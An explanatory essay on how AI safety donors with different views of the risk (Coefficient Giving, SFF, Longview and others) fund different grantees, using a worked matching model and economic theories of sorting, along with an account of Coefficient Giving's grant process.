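# How AI safety donors with different views of the risk end up funding different grantees

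## The donors, their money and what "alarm" means

AI safety is the field that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in it run experiments on AI models, draft laws and treaties, train newcomers and campaign in public. Some work for AI companies or government institutes, but many work for nonprofits that sell little and rely on grants. A small number of donors provide these grants, and one of them, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half of the money.

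Donors disagree about how great the danger is, and so do the organisations they fund. Some think careful engineering will probably be enough for humanity to survive. Others think that anyone who builds a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) in the coming years will probably kill everybody. A grantee's opinion on this may therefore affect its income. Pessimism might attract pessimistic donors and put off the rest, or it might put off or attract nearly everyone, depending largely on who holds the money.

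### Who gives

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, so older grant records and essays use that name. In its press release on the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) described a shift from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising several major donors. That partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. AI is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient Giving supports, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. Other donors have become more important, supplying over $200 million across all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

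Coefficient Giving's staff investigate grants and recommend them to Good Ventures, which can decline. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), the staff wrote that they sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, and that they were advising more than 20 other donors on AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) dates from 2019 and mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Part-time evaluators rate the applicants, and software converts their ratings into grant amounts. Tallinn was the Funder of the 2025 round. In the main round of 2026, he is giving $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online grant platform Manifund, last updated on 1 November. An "SFF grant" from 2026 may therefore be either man's money, whereas in 2025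 it was Tallinn's. Both also back Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026 and which uses a redesigned version of SFF's procedure. At launch, its tentative list of funders included $10 million from Tallinn, conditional on others contributing $10 million, and about $5 million from Moskovitz for the first round.

Donors with less to give could use the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a pooled fund from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It opened in 2017 and closed in August 2026, when its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $352 million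 to AI safety in August 2026 alone, which is about ten times the LTFF's total over nine years.

Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, is mainly an adviser. It designs giving strategies for wealthy people and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. It also runs private funds, among them the Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*|

The adviser Longview runs a fund that raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Outsiders can seldom tell how alarmed Longview's clients are, because they see the adviser and rarely the donor.

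Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on the misuse of AI, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. *Macroscopic Ventures*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in April 2026, lists the first two large investment rounds of the AI company Anthropic among the nonprofit's past investments.

The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to an AI company than any other donor here, because it controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). Only part of that is for safety. The foundation also funds work on curing diseases and on the economic effects of AI, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Update on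 the People-First AI Fund*). By 1 November 2026 it had not published a list of its resilience grants. A halt to the development of superintelligent AI would presumably reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI, so it would be surprising if the foundation funded people who want a halt.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) both receives and gives money. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) credits Tallinn with helping to found and fund it. FLI made eight grants in 2025, the largest of which was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. It also pays online creators for material on AI, and since September 2026 it has given priority to subjects such as the loss of human control.

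Individuals also give. In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years. Anton Makiievskyi put up $1 million for a single open round, which attracted 581 applications and funded 33 projects. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) for a group of donors. Many more donors may follow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith that spending a tenth of such assets each year would come to about $40 billion a year for all causes together. It is unclear how alarmed the new donors will be, or whether they will want to pay for campaigns against the companies that made them rich.

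### How much they give

Most of the figures below come from Manifund, which calls many of its numbers best guesses. The 2025 figure for SFF comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which separates AI funding from the fund's other causes.

| Donor | 2025 | 2026 | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B, forecast | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M, estimate | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
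| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | $200M, an aim since removed from its website | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Macroscopic | about $30M | up to $100M, all its focus areas | 2025: *Macroscopic Ventures*, April 2026; 2026: Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Astralis Foundation (Europe and Asia) | no yearly figure | about $100M, forecast | Manifund, 1 November 2026, from a job posting of August 2026 |
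| SFF | $34.33M, about $29M of it for AI | $63.13M, main round only, all causes | 2025: *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025; 2026: Manifund, figure of 15 October 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | about $45M, first round | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| AISTOF | about $15M | about $40M, estimate | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M, estimate | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
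| FLI | $7.08M | no figure | Manifund, 1 November 2026, from FLI's list of July 2026 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M, forecast | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact (training and small grants) | almost nothing | $11M, forecast | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| Beckers's fund (GTR) | no figure | about $10M, forecast | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M, forecast | Manifund, 1 November 2026 |

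Without adjustment, the rows total about $515 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from a little over two thirds to a little over half, though much of that fall depends on the guess about the OpenAI Foundation.

These sums count some dollars twice, because some funds give money to other funds. When the LTFF closed, it set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start the Transformative AI Fund, so one donor's gift to the LTFF can appear again in another row. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. In 2026 up to 1 November, these came to $2.77 million of the roughly $7 million that Manifund moved. Manifund judges that such repeats do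 not change the big picture, which is surely right for the totals. They matter much more when counting how many independent donors back a grantee, because a group with money from both AISTOF and Manifund may have only one backer.

Moskovitz's money poses a similar problem, though none of it is counted twice. He is the source of most of the money in the Coefficient Giving row, nearly half of SFF's 2026 round and part of Lightcone Commons.

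The rows also measure different things. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving at $409 million for 2025 by adding up the public grants of two funds, while Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and building up the field. The public database also misses some large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving counts commitments, some of which run for several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. Longview's total for 2025 is over $50 million in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, over $60 million in a later post and over $75 million, across all its causes, in a job advertisement of August 2026.

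Forecasts for 2026 are even less reliable. An earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published in the summer, forecast $350 million for Longview and $30 million for SFF. By November, Longview's forecast had fallen by more than 40% and SFF's had doubled.

### What a donor or grantee is alarmed about

A donor's or grantee's level of "alarm" is its overall position on three things that can vary independently. The first is the risk estimate, a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The second is urgency, or how soon it expects the danger. The third is the remedy it favors, which can be as mild as better testing or as drastic as the moratorium position, the view that development of superintelligent AI should stop until somebody can show it to be safe.

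Coefficient Giving is a case where they diverge. It is alarmed about urgency. The head of its AI safety grantmaking wrote in a September 2026 post that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years, though they were uncertain of the projections, and a team there plans specifically for that case. There is little public evidence of the organisation's view on probability. Berger, recalling for Smith the reasoning that first drew it to AI about ten years earlier, said, "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". The remark included no number, and his present estimate could be quite different. As for remedies, the grants its staff praised in the same post went to research on controlling AI models, alignment work and public data on AI progress.

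Tallinn's stated priorities for SFF go further on remedies. They include speed limits on AI, veto committees, off-switches and certification of data centres, alongside less restrictive projects such as AI for healthcare. Several of these would use the law to slow the companies down, which goes well beyond testing their products, but none necessarily amounts to a moratorium.

A person's risk estimate alone is a poor guide to which remedy they will favour. Two invented grantees, Harbour Lab and the Lantern Campaign, both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if nothing changes. Harbour Lab believes that better tests and controls on AI models would cut this to 12 per cent, but that a campaign for a moratorium would cut it only to 19, because governments will not agree and any companies that did stop would be the careful ones. Lantern believes that tests would cut it only to 19 per cent,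 because a system much cleverer than its examiners could pass any test they devised. It believes that a ban enforced by the major powers would cut it to 8 per cent, and that such a ban has a fair chance of happening.

Harbour Lab and Lantern both put the risk at 20 per cent, but Harbour Lab wants money for engineers and computers, while Lantern wants it for organisers and lobbyists. Each thinks a grant to the other would achieve almost nothing. Lantern may even think Harbour Lab does harm by making the companies look safe. They disagree about how much each remedy would lower the risk, so a donor who shares their estimate could side with either of them.

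A grantee's choice of remedy can also depend on how soon it expects the danger. If both grantees came to expect it in two years instead of twenty, Harbour Lab might doubt that its research would finish in time, and Lantern might have the same doubt about its treaty. Either could then change its remedy while keeping its estimate of the risk at 20 per cent.

Few donors or grantees publish a risk estimate, so the remedies they favour often have to serve as a proxy. This proxy is usable but can mislead. Sorting organisations by remedy would put Harbour Lab under "moderate" and Lantern under "alarmed", although they are equally pessimistic. Evidence that donors avoid moratorium groups concerns a remedy, so it may not apply to a pessimistic researcher who wants more experiments.

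### Three patterns to tell apart

Suppose for simplicity that each donor and each grantee is either alarmed or moderate. That gives four pairings, and the patterns differ in which pairings are common.

Under sorting, grantees get their money mainly from donors about as alarmed as they are. Alarmed donors rarely fund moderate grantees, or the reverse. Little overlap between the grant lists of alarmed and moderate donors would be evidence of sorting. Stronger evidence would be a grantee that publicly grew more alarmed, lost its moderate donors and gained alarmed ones.

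A uniform premium or penalty means that alarm moves a grantee's chances in the same direction with nearly every donor. Under a uniform penalty, even alarmed donors would turn down alarmed applicants more often than moderate applicants of similar quality, perhaps because they think moderates get a better hearing in government. Under a uniform premium, even moderate donors would prefer the alarmed applicants.

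In nested funding, alarmed donors fund grantees of all views, while moderate donors fund few of the most alarmed grantees. Co-funding, in which two or more donors fund the same grantee in the same period, would reveal this pattern. Moderate grantees would often have both kinds of donor, while the most alarmed would have only alarmed donors.

To an alarmed grantee, nested funding feels much like a uniform penalty, because in both cases speaking up loses donors and gains none. The difference is that under nested funding, alarmed donors do not hold alarm against an applicant.

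Differences in donors' budgets make the funding patterns harder to interpret. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed about ten times what SFF recommended. If every donor funded only grantees who shared its view of the risk, and Coefficient Giving's view was moderate, alarmed grantees would receive much less money than moderate ones. Dollar totals could then give the false impression that donors were penalizing alarm, so it is necessary to check which donors funded which grantees.

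Donors may also leave a group unfunded for reasons unrelated to alarm. Coefficient Giving has written that some conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures, and that many grantees want only a minority of their money from any single source. In the discussion under Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member added that good organisations can be underfunded because nobody has had time to look at them. A list of grants doesn't show whether a missing organisation is still waiting for review or was rejected for wanting a moratorium.

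## A simple model of matching donors and grantees

Even if every donor simply funds the organisations it agrees with, grantees with different views can end up with very different incomes. A small worked model shows how. Its donors, grantees and amounts are imaginary, and real donors choose less mechanically. The model also reduces a level of alarm to a single number, the risk estimate, so it would not distinguish Harbour Lab from the Lantern Campaign, which both put the risk at 20 per cent but want different remedies.

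### How each donor chooses

In the model, donor f has a budget B_f, a preferred risk estimate a_f and a tolerance t_f. The tolerance is the number of percentage points by which a grantee can differ from the donor's preference before the donor loses interest entirely. Grantee i has a risk estimate a_i and a quality q_i, which stands for how well it does its work. All donors agree about quality. Each donor gives each grantee a score:

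score = q_i × max(0, 1 − |a_i − a_f| / t_f)

The bars around a_i − a_f mean the size of the gap, whichever number is higher. The score equals the grantee's quality when there is no gap, falls in a straight line as the gap widens, and reaches zero when the gap equals the tolerance. The "max" keeps the score at zero for wider gaps. The donor divides its whole budget in proportion to the scores, so a grantee with twice another's score gets twice the money.

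In this example, three grantees of equal quality (q = 1) estimate the risk at 10%, 40% and 90%. A moderate donor has $100 million, prefers an estimate of 15% and has a tolerance of 30 points. The 10% grantee is 5 points from that donor's preferred estimate, so its score with the donor is 1 − 5/30, or about 0.83. An alarmed donor has $30 million, prefers an estimate of 70% and has a tolerance of 40 points.

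| Grantee's risk estimate | Moderate donor's score | Moderate donor's grant | Alarmed donor's score | Alarmed donor's grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.83 | $83.3M | 0 | $0 | $83.3M |
| 40% | 0.17 | $16.7M | 0.25 | $10M | $26.7M |
| 90% | 0 | $0 | 0.50 | $20M | $20M |

This is strong sorting, because the 10% grantee and the 90% grantee have no donor in common. The 90% grantee gets less than a quarter of what the 10% grantee gets, even though neither donor penalizes grantees for pessimism. The alarmed donor gives the 90% grantee twice as much as the 40% grantee. From the totals alone, it would look as if both donors penalized pessimism.

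The gap between these two budgets is mild by the standards of the field, where the ratio of Coefficient Giving to SFF was about ten to one in 2025. With $300 million against $30 million, the totals would be $250 million, $60 million and $20 million. (Nobody outside those two funders knows what preferred estimate or tolerance would describe them, so this says something about the ratio and nothing about the funders.)

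### Equal budgets and crowded positions

If each donor has $65 million instead, the 10% grantee gets about $54 million, the 40% grantee about $33 million and the 90% grantee about $43 million. The most pessimistic grantee still gets less than the most optimistic one, but the grantee in the middle now gets the least.

The 40% grantee is the only one funded by both donors, but each donor prefers a different grantee. It gets a sixth of the moderate donor's budget and a third of the alarmed donor's, while the 10% grantee gets the rest of the moderate donor's budget and the 90% grantee gets the rest of the alarmed donor's. With these preferences, the 40% grantee receives the least money whenever neither donor has more than twice the other's budget. When the moderate donor has $100 million and the alarmed donor has $30 million, the 40% grantee receives about $27 million, more than the 90% grantee's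 $20 million.

The number of competitors matters as much as the budgets. Suppose the budgets are again $100 million and $30 million, but five grantees hold the 10% position instead of one. The moderate donor's scores now add up to 4.33 instead of 1, while its budget stays the same. Each of the five gets about $19 million, the 40% grantee gets about $14 million, and the 90% grantee still gets $20 million. The moderate donor has more than three times the alarmed donor's money, but it is split among so many grantees that none of them gets more than the 90% grantee.

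The moderate position still receives more money in total. Its five grantees together receive $96 million, or about $19 million each on average, against $20 million for the only organisation at 90%. Someone deciding where to work or what to found cares about income per organisation, but someone asking which ideas about AI get a hearing probably cares about the total behind each idea.

Sorting and equal reward are therefore separate claims. Sorting is about which donors fund which grantees, while the funding that a given level of alarm attracts depends on the budgets of the donors who like it and on how many other grantees compete for the same money. Even if grant records showed perfect sorting, pessimists could be doing better or worse than everyone else.

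### Nested funding and a uniform penalty in the same model

The formula can also produce the rival patterns. Funding becomes nested if the donors keep their first budgets and the alarmed donor's tolerance rises from 40 points to 80. That donor now funds all three grantees, while the moderate donor still gives the 90% grantee nothing. The grantees' totals become about $88 million, $28 million and $14 million. The most pessimistic grantee loses $6 million because its only donor now spreads its budget more widely.

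In the uniform-penalty case, the tolerance returns to 40 and every donor halves its quality rating for the 90% grantee. A donor might do this if near-certainty of catastrophe made a grant look less useful. The alarmed donor now splits its money evenly between the 40% and 90% grantees, and the totals become about $83 million, $32 million and $15 million.

Nested funding and the penalty give the 90% grantee nearly the same income, $14 million in one case and $15 million in the other, but for largely unrelated reasons. The two can be told apart only by the alarmed donor's list of grants. Under nested funding, that list includes the 10% grantee, which receives $4.6 million. Under the penalty, the 10% grantee gets nothing from the alarmed donor, and the 90% grantee gets no more than the 40% grantee, even though its views are closer to the donor's.

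*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak's study of employers and workers who care about a mission, describes this distinction as horizontal versus vertical matching. Matching is horizontal when no pair is more productive than another once everyone has found a suitable partner, and vertical when some people are more productive whoever they work with. Sorting by alarm is horizontal, but a uniform premium or penalty treats alarm as vertical, as though a pessimistic grantee were better or worse than others whoever funds them.

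Their model also gives a reason why sorting might be a good use of money as well as a matter of taste. A worker's effort, which equals the chance that the project succeeds, is the sum of the bonus on offer and the worker's own concern for the mission. Suppose the employer values success at 0.5, a worker who shares the mission values it at 0.4, and a worker who doesn't share it values it at 0.1. If neither worker has attractive alternatives, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between its own valuation and the worker's. The worker who shares the mission gets a bonus of 0.05 and puts in effort of 0.45, while the other gets 0.20 and puts in only 0.30. Similarly, a donor may need fewer conditions and less checking with a grantee that already wants what the donor wants. Besley and Ghatak also note a drawback: organisations built around a shared mission tend to become conservative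 and hard to redirect, which seems relevant to a field that changes as fast as AI.

### Sorting among towns

The best-known account of sorting is about towns. Tiebout (1956) wrote *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* in reply to the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who had argued that no market could determine how much to spend on public goods. People benefit from such goods whether or not they pay, so someone who expects to be taxed according to how much they say they value national defence will understate that value and hope that others pay.

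Tiebout argued that local services such as schools, police and beaches can escape this problem. Towns offer roughly fixed combinations of taxes and services, and people move to the town that suits them best. Moving reveals what they want, just as buying something in a shop does. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each resident can get to their ideal combination. Towns don't have to adapt to residents' preferences. In Tiebout's account, the economic system "adopts" the towns that attract enough residents.

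In Tiebout's terms, AI safety donors are the residents and grantees are the towns. A grantee can keep its view of the risk and wait for donors who share it, and donors show their views by which grantees they fund. Tiebout assumes that people can move freely, which is one of his less realistic assumptions. It fits large donors better than it fits families, because moving a donation is much easier than moving house.

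His other assumptions fit less well. He supposed that residents know what every town offers, but good applicants can go without money because no grantmaker has had time to look at them. He also supposed that there are many towns, and his model needs a large population to fill them. AI safety has plenty of grantees but few major donors. Among thousands of residents, somebody will probably like any reasonable town, but when there are only a dozen donors, there may be none whose views are close to a given sensible position.

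Towns can also fill up. Tiebout imagined a community whose beach has room for only 13,000 people. Others who want to live there must accept their next choice, and they lose less if a similar town exists. Similarly, a small research group can sensibly spend only so much money. Suppose that, with the first budgets, the single 10% grantee can use only $50 million. The moderate donor gives its leftover money to the 40% grantee, the only other one it likes at all. That grantee's income rises from about $27 million to $60 million, so the middle position is now the best funded. The 90% grantee still gets $20 million.

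The assumption that fails most badly is that one town's spending doesn't affect its neighbours. Tiebout knew that it often does. A town gains if the next one sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if the next one has poor policing. Where such effects are large enough, he thought, some integration of towns might be justified. In AI safety, such effects are nearly all that matters. If a grantee lowers the risk of catastrophe, it does so for everyone, including donors who gave it nothing. If a moratorium campaign is right that safety testing gives companies false credibility, other donors' grants for testing harm its cause. AI safety is closer to national defence than to a local good such as a beach. Tiebout's argument can therefore explain why like-minded donors and grantees find each other, but it gives little reason to think that the resulting total, or its division, is a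 good one.

His argument also doesn't require the towns to be equally rich. Two towns could suit their residents perfectly even if one collected about three times as much tax as the other, which is roughly the ratio of the $100 million to the $30 million.

### Charities along a line

Rose-Ackerman (1982), in *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, modelled charities as points on a single line that she called "ideology". Each donor has a favourite point on the line and likes charities less the further they are from it. Each charity stays where its manager's convictions put it and describes its position truthfully in its brochures. The alarm model has much the same layout, with risk estimates in place of ideology.

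She assumes that a donor's favourite point is unrelated to the donor's income, so no part of the line is richer just because of the views held there. The alarm model drops this assumption by giving the moderate donor more money, which accounts for most of the gap between the 10% and 90% grantees in the first example. The gap is about $63 million there, but about $11 million when the budgets are equal. This link between views and money is also why it matters so much who the richest donors are in a field with so few of them.

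Rose-Ackerman also let anyone start a new charity anywhere on the line. The first newcomers can increase the total available for charitable work, because some donors prefer their views and give more than before. Later ones mostly take donors from charities with similar views. If nothing limits entry, new charities keep appearing until charities are very small and the newest spends almost everything it raises on fundraising. She didn't think real charities had reached that point, because donors are loyal to established names and few people want to found charities. But she saw a lasting conflict between the variety of charities and the amount of services they deliver.

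Her result depends on someone being willing to take up any position. If founders cared only about income, new ones would choose less crowded positions, and incomes would tend to even out. But a founder who thinks the risk is 10% is unlikely to start a moratorium campaign just because there is less competition for alarmed donors. Crowding at one level of alarm can therefore last a long time.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

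Each donor in the model has a fixed budget. To keep all five moderate grantees at $83 million each, the moderate donor would have to spend about $433 million instead of $100 million. Some real donors spend more when good applicants turn up, so crowding matters less for them. A fixed budget also forces donors to spend on poor matches. If the 90% grantee closed, the 40% grantee would get all of the alarmed donor's $30 million, despite a score of only 0.25. A real donor might well save the money for a better year.

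Donors in the model also ignore each other's gifts, but there is evidence that donors to ordinary charities take other gifts into account. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* reports an estimate by the economist Abigail Payne that private giving to a charity fell by about half the amount of its government grant. Some of that fall can come from the charity doing less fundraising. *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations* (Hagen 2024) starts from a model of two charities, each with its own supporters, in which a charity that gets government money does less fundraising.

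Suppose the alarmed donor behaves like Payne's private givers. For every dollar the moderate donor gives the 40% grantee, the alarmed donor withholds 50 cents and gives it to the 90% grantee instead. The 40% grantee's funding falls from about $27 million to $18 million, and the 90% grantee's rises from $20 million to $28 million, so the 90% grantee now receives more. Payne measured government grants and private gifts, so one half may be quite wrong for a few large donors who talk to each other. The direction of the effect seems plausible, since an alarmed donor has good reason to fund work that the moderate donor won't.

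A bigger assumption is that grantees are honest about their positions. With the first budgets, the grantee with a 90% estimate could claim 15%, the estimate the moderate donor likes best, and collect $50 million instead of $20 million. It would gain more from misrepresenting itself if the moderate donor were richer.

*Ideals versus Dollars* (Rose-Ackerman 1987) examines charities whose managers face this tension between conviction and income. In the paper, managers have strong philosophical or professional commitments, and soliciting donors who only partly share those commitments is costly. When such a manager receives untied money (a lump-sum government grant or income from an unrestricted endowment), she doesn't spend all of it on more services. She also uses it to cut back on fundraising, so the charity relies less on donors with different preferences and becomes less accountable to its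 private donors.

In the alarm model, suppose the 90% grantee needs $40 million a year. If it gets only $20 million from the alarmed donor, it must either shrink or move its stated estimate towards the moderate donor's. Another $20 million a year in unrestricted money would let it avoid both. Two grantees with the same views and the same donors could therefore say quite different things in public if only one of them has a reserve.

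Not every manager would use a reserve in this way. *Donors, Ideologues, and Bureaucrats* (2009) distinguishes ideologically driven managers, who prefer donors with matching ideologies, from bureaucratic ones, who prefer to run large organisations. An ideologue who puts the risk at 90% would probably keep that position with $20 million, while a bureaucrat would be tempted to claim 15% to attract more money. If bureaucrats are common, donors and grantees will appear to match closely, partly because grantees have changed their stated views to suit donors. Grant records can therefore look the same whether grantees believe what they say or have adjusted it to win funding.

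The last important assumption is that each donor decides independently. In practice many donors share advisers, such as the staff of Coefficient Giving or Longview. Suppose the alarmed donor gives half of its $30 million to the moderate donor's staff, who spend it according to the moderate donor's preferences. The 90% grantee's income halves, to $10 million, and the 10% grantee's rises to about $96 million, even though the number of donors and their opinions about AI haven't changed. Shared advice also means that an applicant rejected by one donor is more likely to be rejected by the next.

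The model leaves out some benefits of pooling money, such as letting applicants apply once instead of ten times. Rose-Ackerman raised the same issue in 1982 about united funds, which run one appeal on behalf of many charities. She thought they could be a reasonable compromise because they cut the cost of fundraising. But they can make it hard for charities with unusual ideologies to survive, and they leave donors with minority preferences worse off, so she wanted close scrutiny of how the funds admit new members.

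## How Coefficient Giving chooses, and what it turns away

Coefficient Giving's staff turn down most of what they see. They advise many donors besides Good Ventures, so an organisation they turn down may lose several possible donors at once. Outsiders can rarely tell whether how alarmed an organisation is about AI affected the decision, because the staff seldom explain their refusals and rule out some organisations before they apply.

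### The path of a grant

A grant usually begins when a grant investigator on the staff notices a promising person or organisation. The investigator arranges a conversation and, if still interested, writes a short case for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague agrees, the investigator typically spends one to three months on the details, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The potential grantee spends about 20 hours answering questions about its plans, the difficulties it expects and what it would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator then sends a fuller case to senior leadership, who usually decide within two weeks.

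That decision is still only a recommendation. Good Ventures, or another partner such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, does its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient Giving's leadership has conditionally approved have been paid, and most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. Yet Coefficient Giving's staff say that Good Ventures sometimes passes up opportunities they consider outstanding. Most likely, the staff know fairly well what Good Ventures won't fund, and either drop such proposals early or take them to another donor. If so, grantees that don't suit Good Ventures would not appear among the rejected recommendations.

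Renewals can skip the first stage if they aren't much larger than the last grant, and certain senior staff can spend a small pool of money outside the normal approval process. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had a "50/40/10 rule", under which senior staff had to understand and agree with at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. This left officers some room to make grants that senior staff doubted.

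The process has since become faster. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that a typical grant in its AI and biosecurity work needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Because applicants have fewer people to convince, their chances probably depend more on which investigator they meet.

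Some programmes also take applications. A public call for technical research helped Coefficient Giving increase its funding in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The AI governance team closed its call on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* explains that the team wanted to spend more time looking for important gaps itself and will probably open more calls later. General applications were still open in the summer, when Manifund counted about 70 staff working on AI safety.

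The shift from open calls to staff searches matters for unusual grantees. Someone with a remedy that no investigator has thought of can propose it in an application, whereas a search tends to find what the searcher already thinks is missing. Berger seems aware of this danger. He wrote in his March 2026 letter that Coefficient Giving should avoid the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost as subcontractors who fill slots in the funder's plan. He also wants his staff to take more responsibility for whole problems, and admits that the two aims are in tension.

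### What the staff say about refusals

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance and policy grants, described what the AI teams do and don't fund because he kept hearing what he considered misconceptions. He wrote that they decline the vast majority of the opportunities they come across, and that most of the guesses he had heard about their reasons were wrong. They may decline a good project because it suits another donor better or isn't a priority that quarter. A grant also isn't an endorsement. His organisation has funded hundreds of people who reject basic premises of its work, including that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Its grantees often advocate different, and sometimes nearly opposite, policies.

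A refusal can have many causes, so one unfunded moratorium group is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving chooses. Twenty would be better evidence if they were good applicants and staff had time to review them.

According to Muehlhauser, Coefficient Giving's staff are unsure how large the risk is, which dangers are worst, when they might arrive and what would help. They have therefore put most of their AI money into training people and producing basic knowledge, and less into advocacy for particular interventions. Berger likewise writes in his letter that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its funding across work that looks useful in many different futures.

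A moratorium campaign is nearly the opposite kind of bet, because it does good mainly if superintelligence is about as dangerous as the campaigners think and governments can be persuaded to act together. An uncertain donor may decline to fund it without thinking the campaigners foolish. That donor would have similar reasons to decline a group whose only purpose was to repeal AI regulation.

In their October 2025 essay, the staff gave other donors several reasons to join them, including that outsiders could correct the staff's blind spots. For example, the staff had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and they were glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of it. They also estimated that they could usually offer an outside donor opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

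If Good Ventures worked down its advisers' list from the best opportunity to the worst, the best one left over would be about as good as the last one it funded. The gap in that estimate therefore suggests that Good Ventures turns down some better opportunities. Part of the gap arises because a dollar from a new donor can be worth more to a policy group than a dollar from its usual one. Coefficient Giving points out that conservative groups gain from having visibly conservative donors, and European groups from having European ones. But the essay also lists work outside Good Ventures' scope as a reason for the gap, so the donors' preferences evidently exclude some work that the staff rate highly.

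Grantees also limit how much they take from one donor. Suppose an organisation needs $10 million and wants no more than 40% of its income from Good Ventures. If it raises $6 million elsewhere, it can take $4 million. If it raises only $3 million, it can take $2 million, which leaves it with half its budget even if Good Ventures would give more. Two donors who fund the same organisation may be doing so because it wanted a second donor, so their shared support is little evidence of whether they agree.

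Organisations that Good Ventures won't fund may still get money from other donors the staff advise. Muehlhauser says these donors turn down most recommendations, but that the recommended organisations often end up with funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed with him about how much this helps, estimating that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving the staff influenced in 2024, after allowing for grants other donors would have made anyway. Muehlhauser rejected that figure, particularly for his own team. In 2025 the other donors supplied about a fifth of the total for all causes.

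### The Good Ventures withdrawal

Those preferences became much more visible in June 2024, when Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, wouldn't expand into new causes in the near term. The areas it left made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that it was stretched too thin across so many subjects and wanted to concentrate on strategies in which its leaders felt more "bought in". Good Ventures made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and conceded that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

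On 14 June, Berger (2024) told the effective altruism movement the news in *An update from Good Ventures*. He named one subject, whether digital minds might deserve moral concern, that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Neither organisation published a full list of excluded subjects. People in the affected fields reported cuts to work on wild animals and invertebrates, and to projects of the rationality community, a loose group interested in clear reasoning and centred on the forum LessWrong. Many of the earliest writers about AI risk came from that community.

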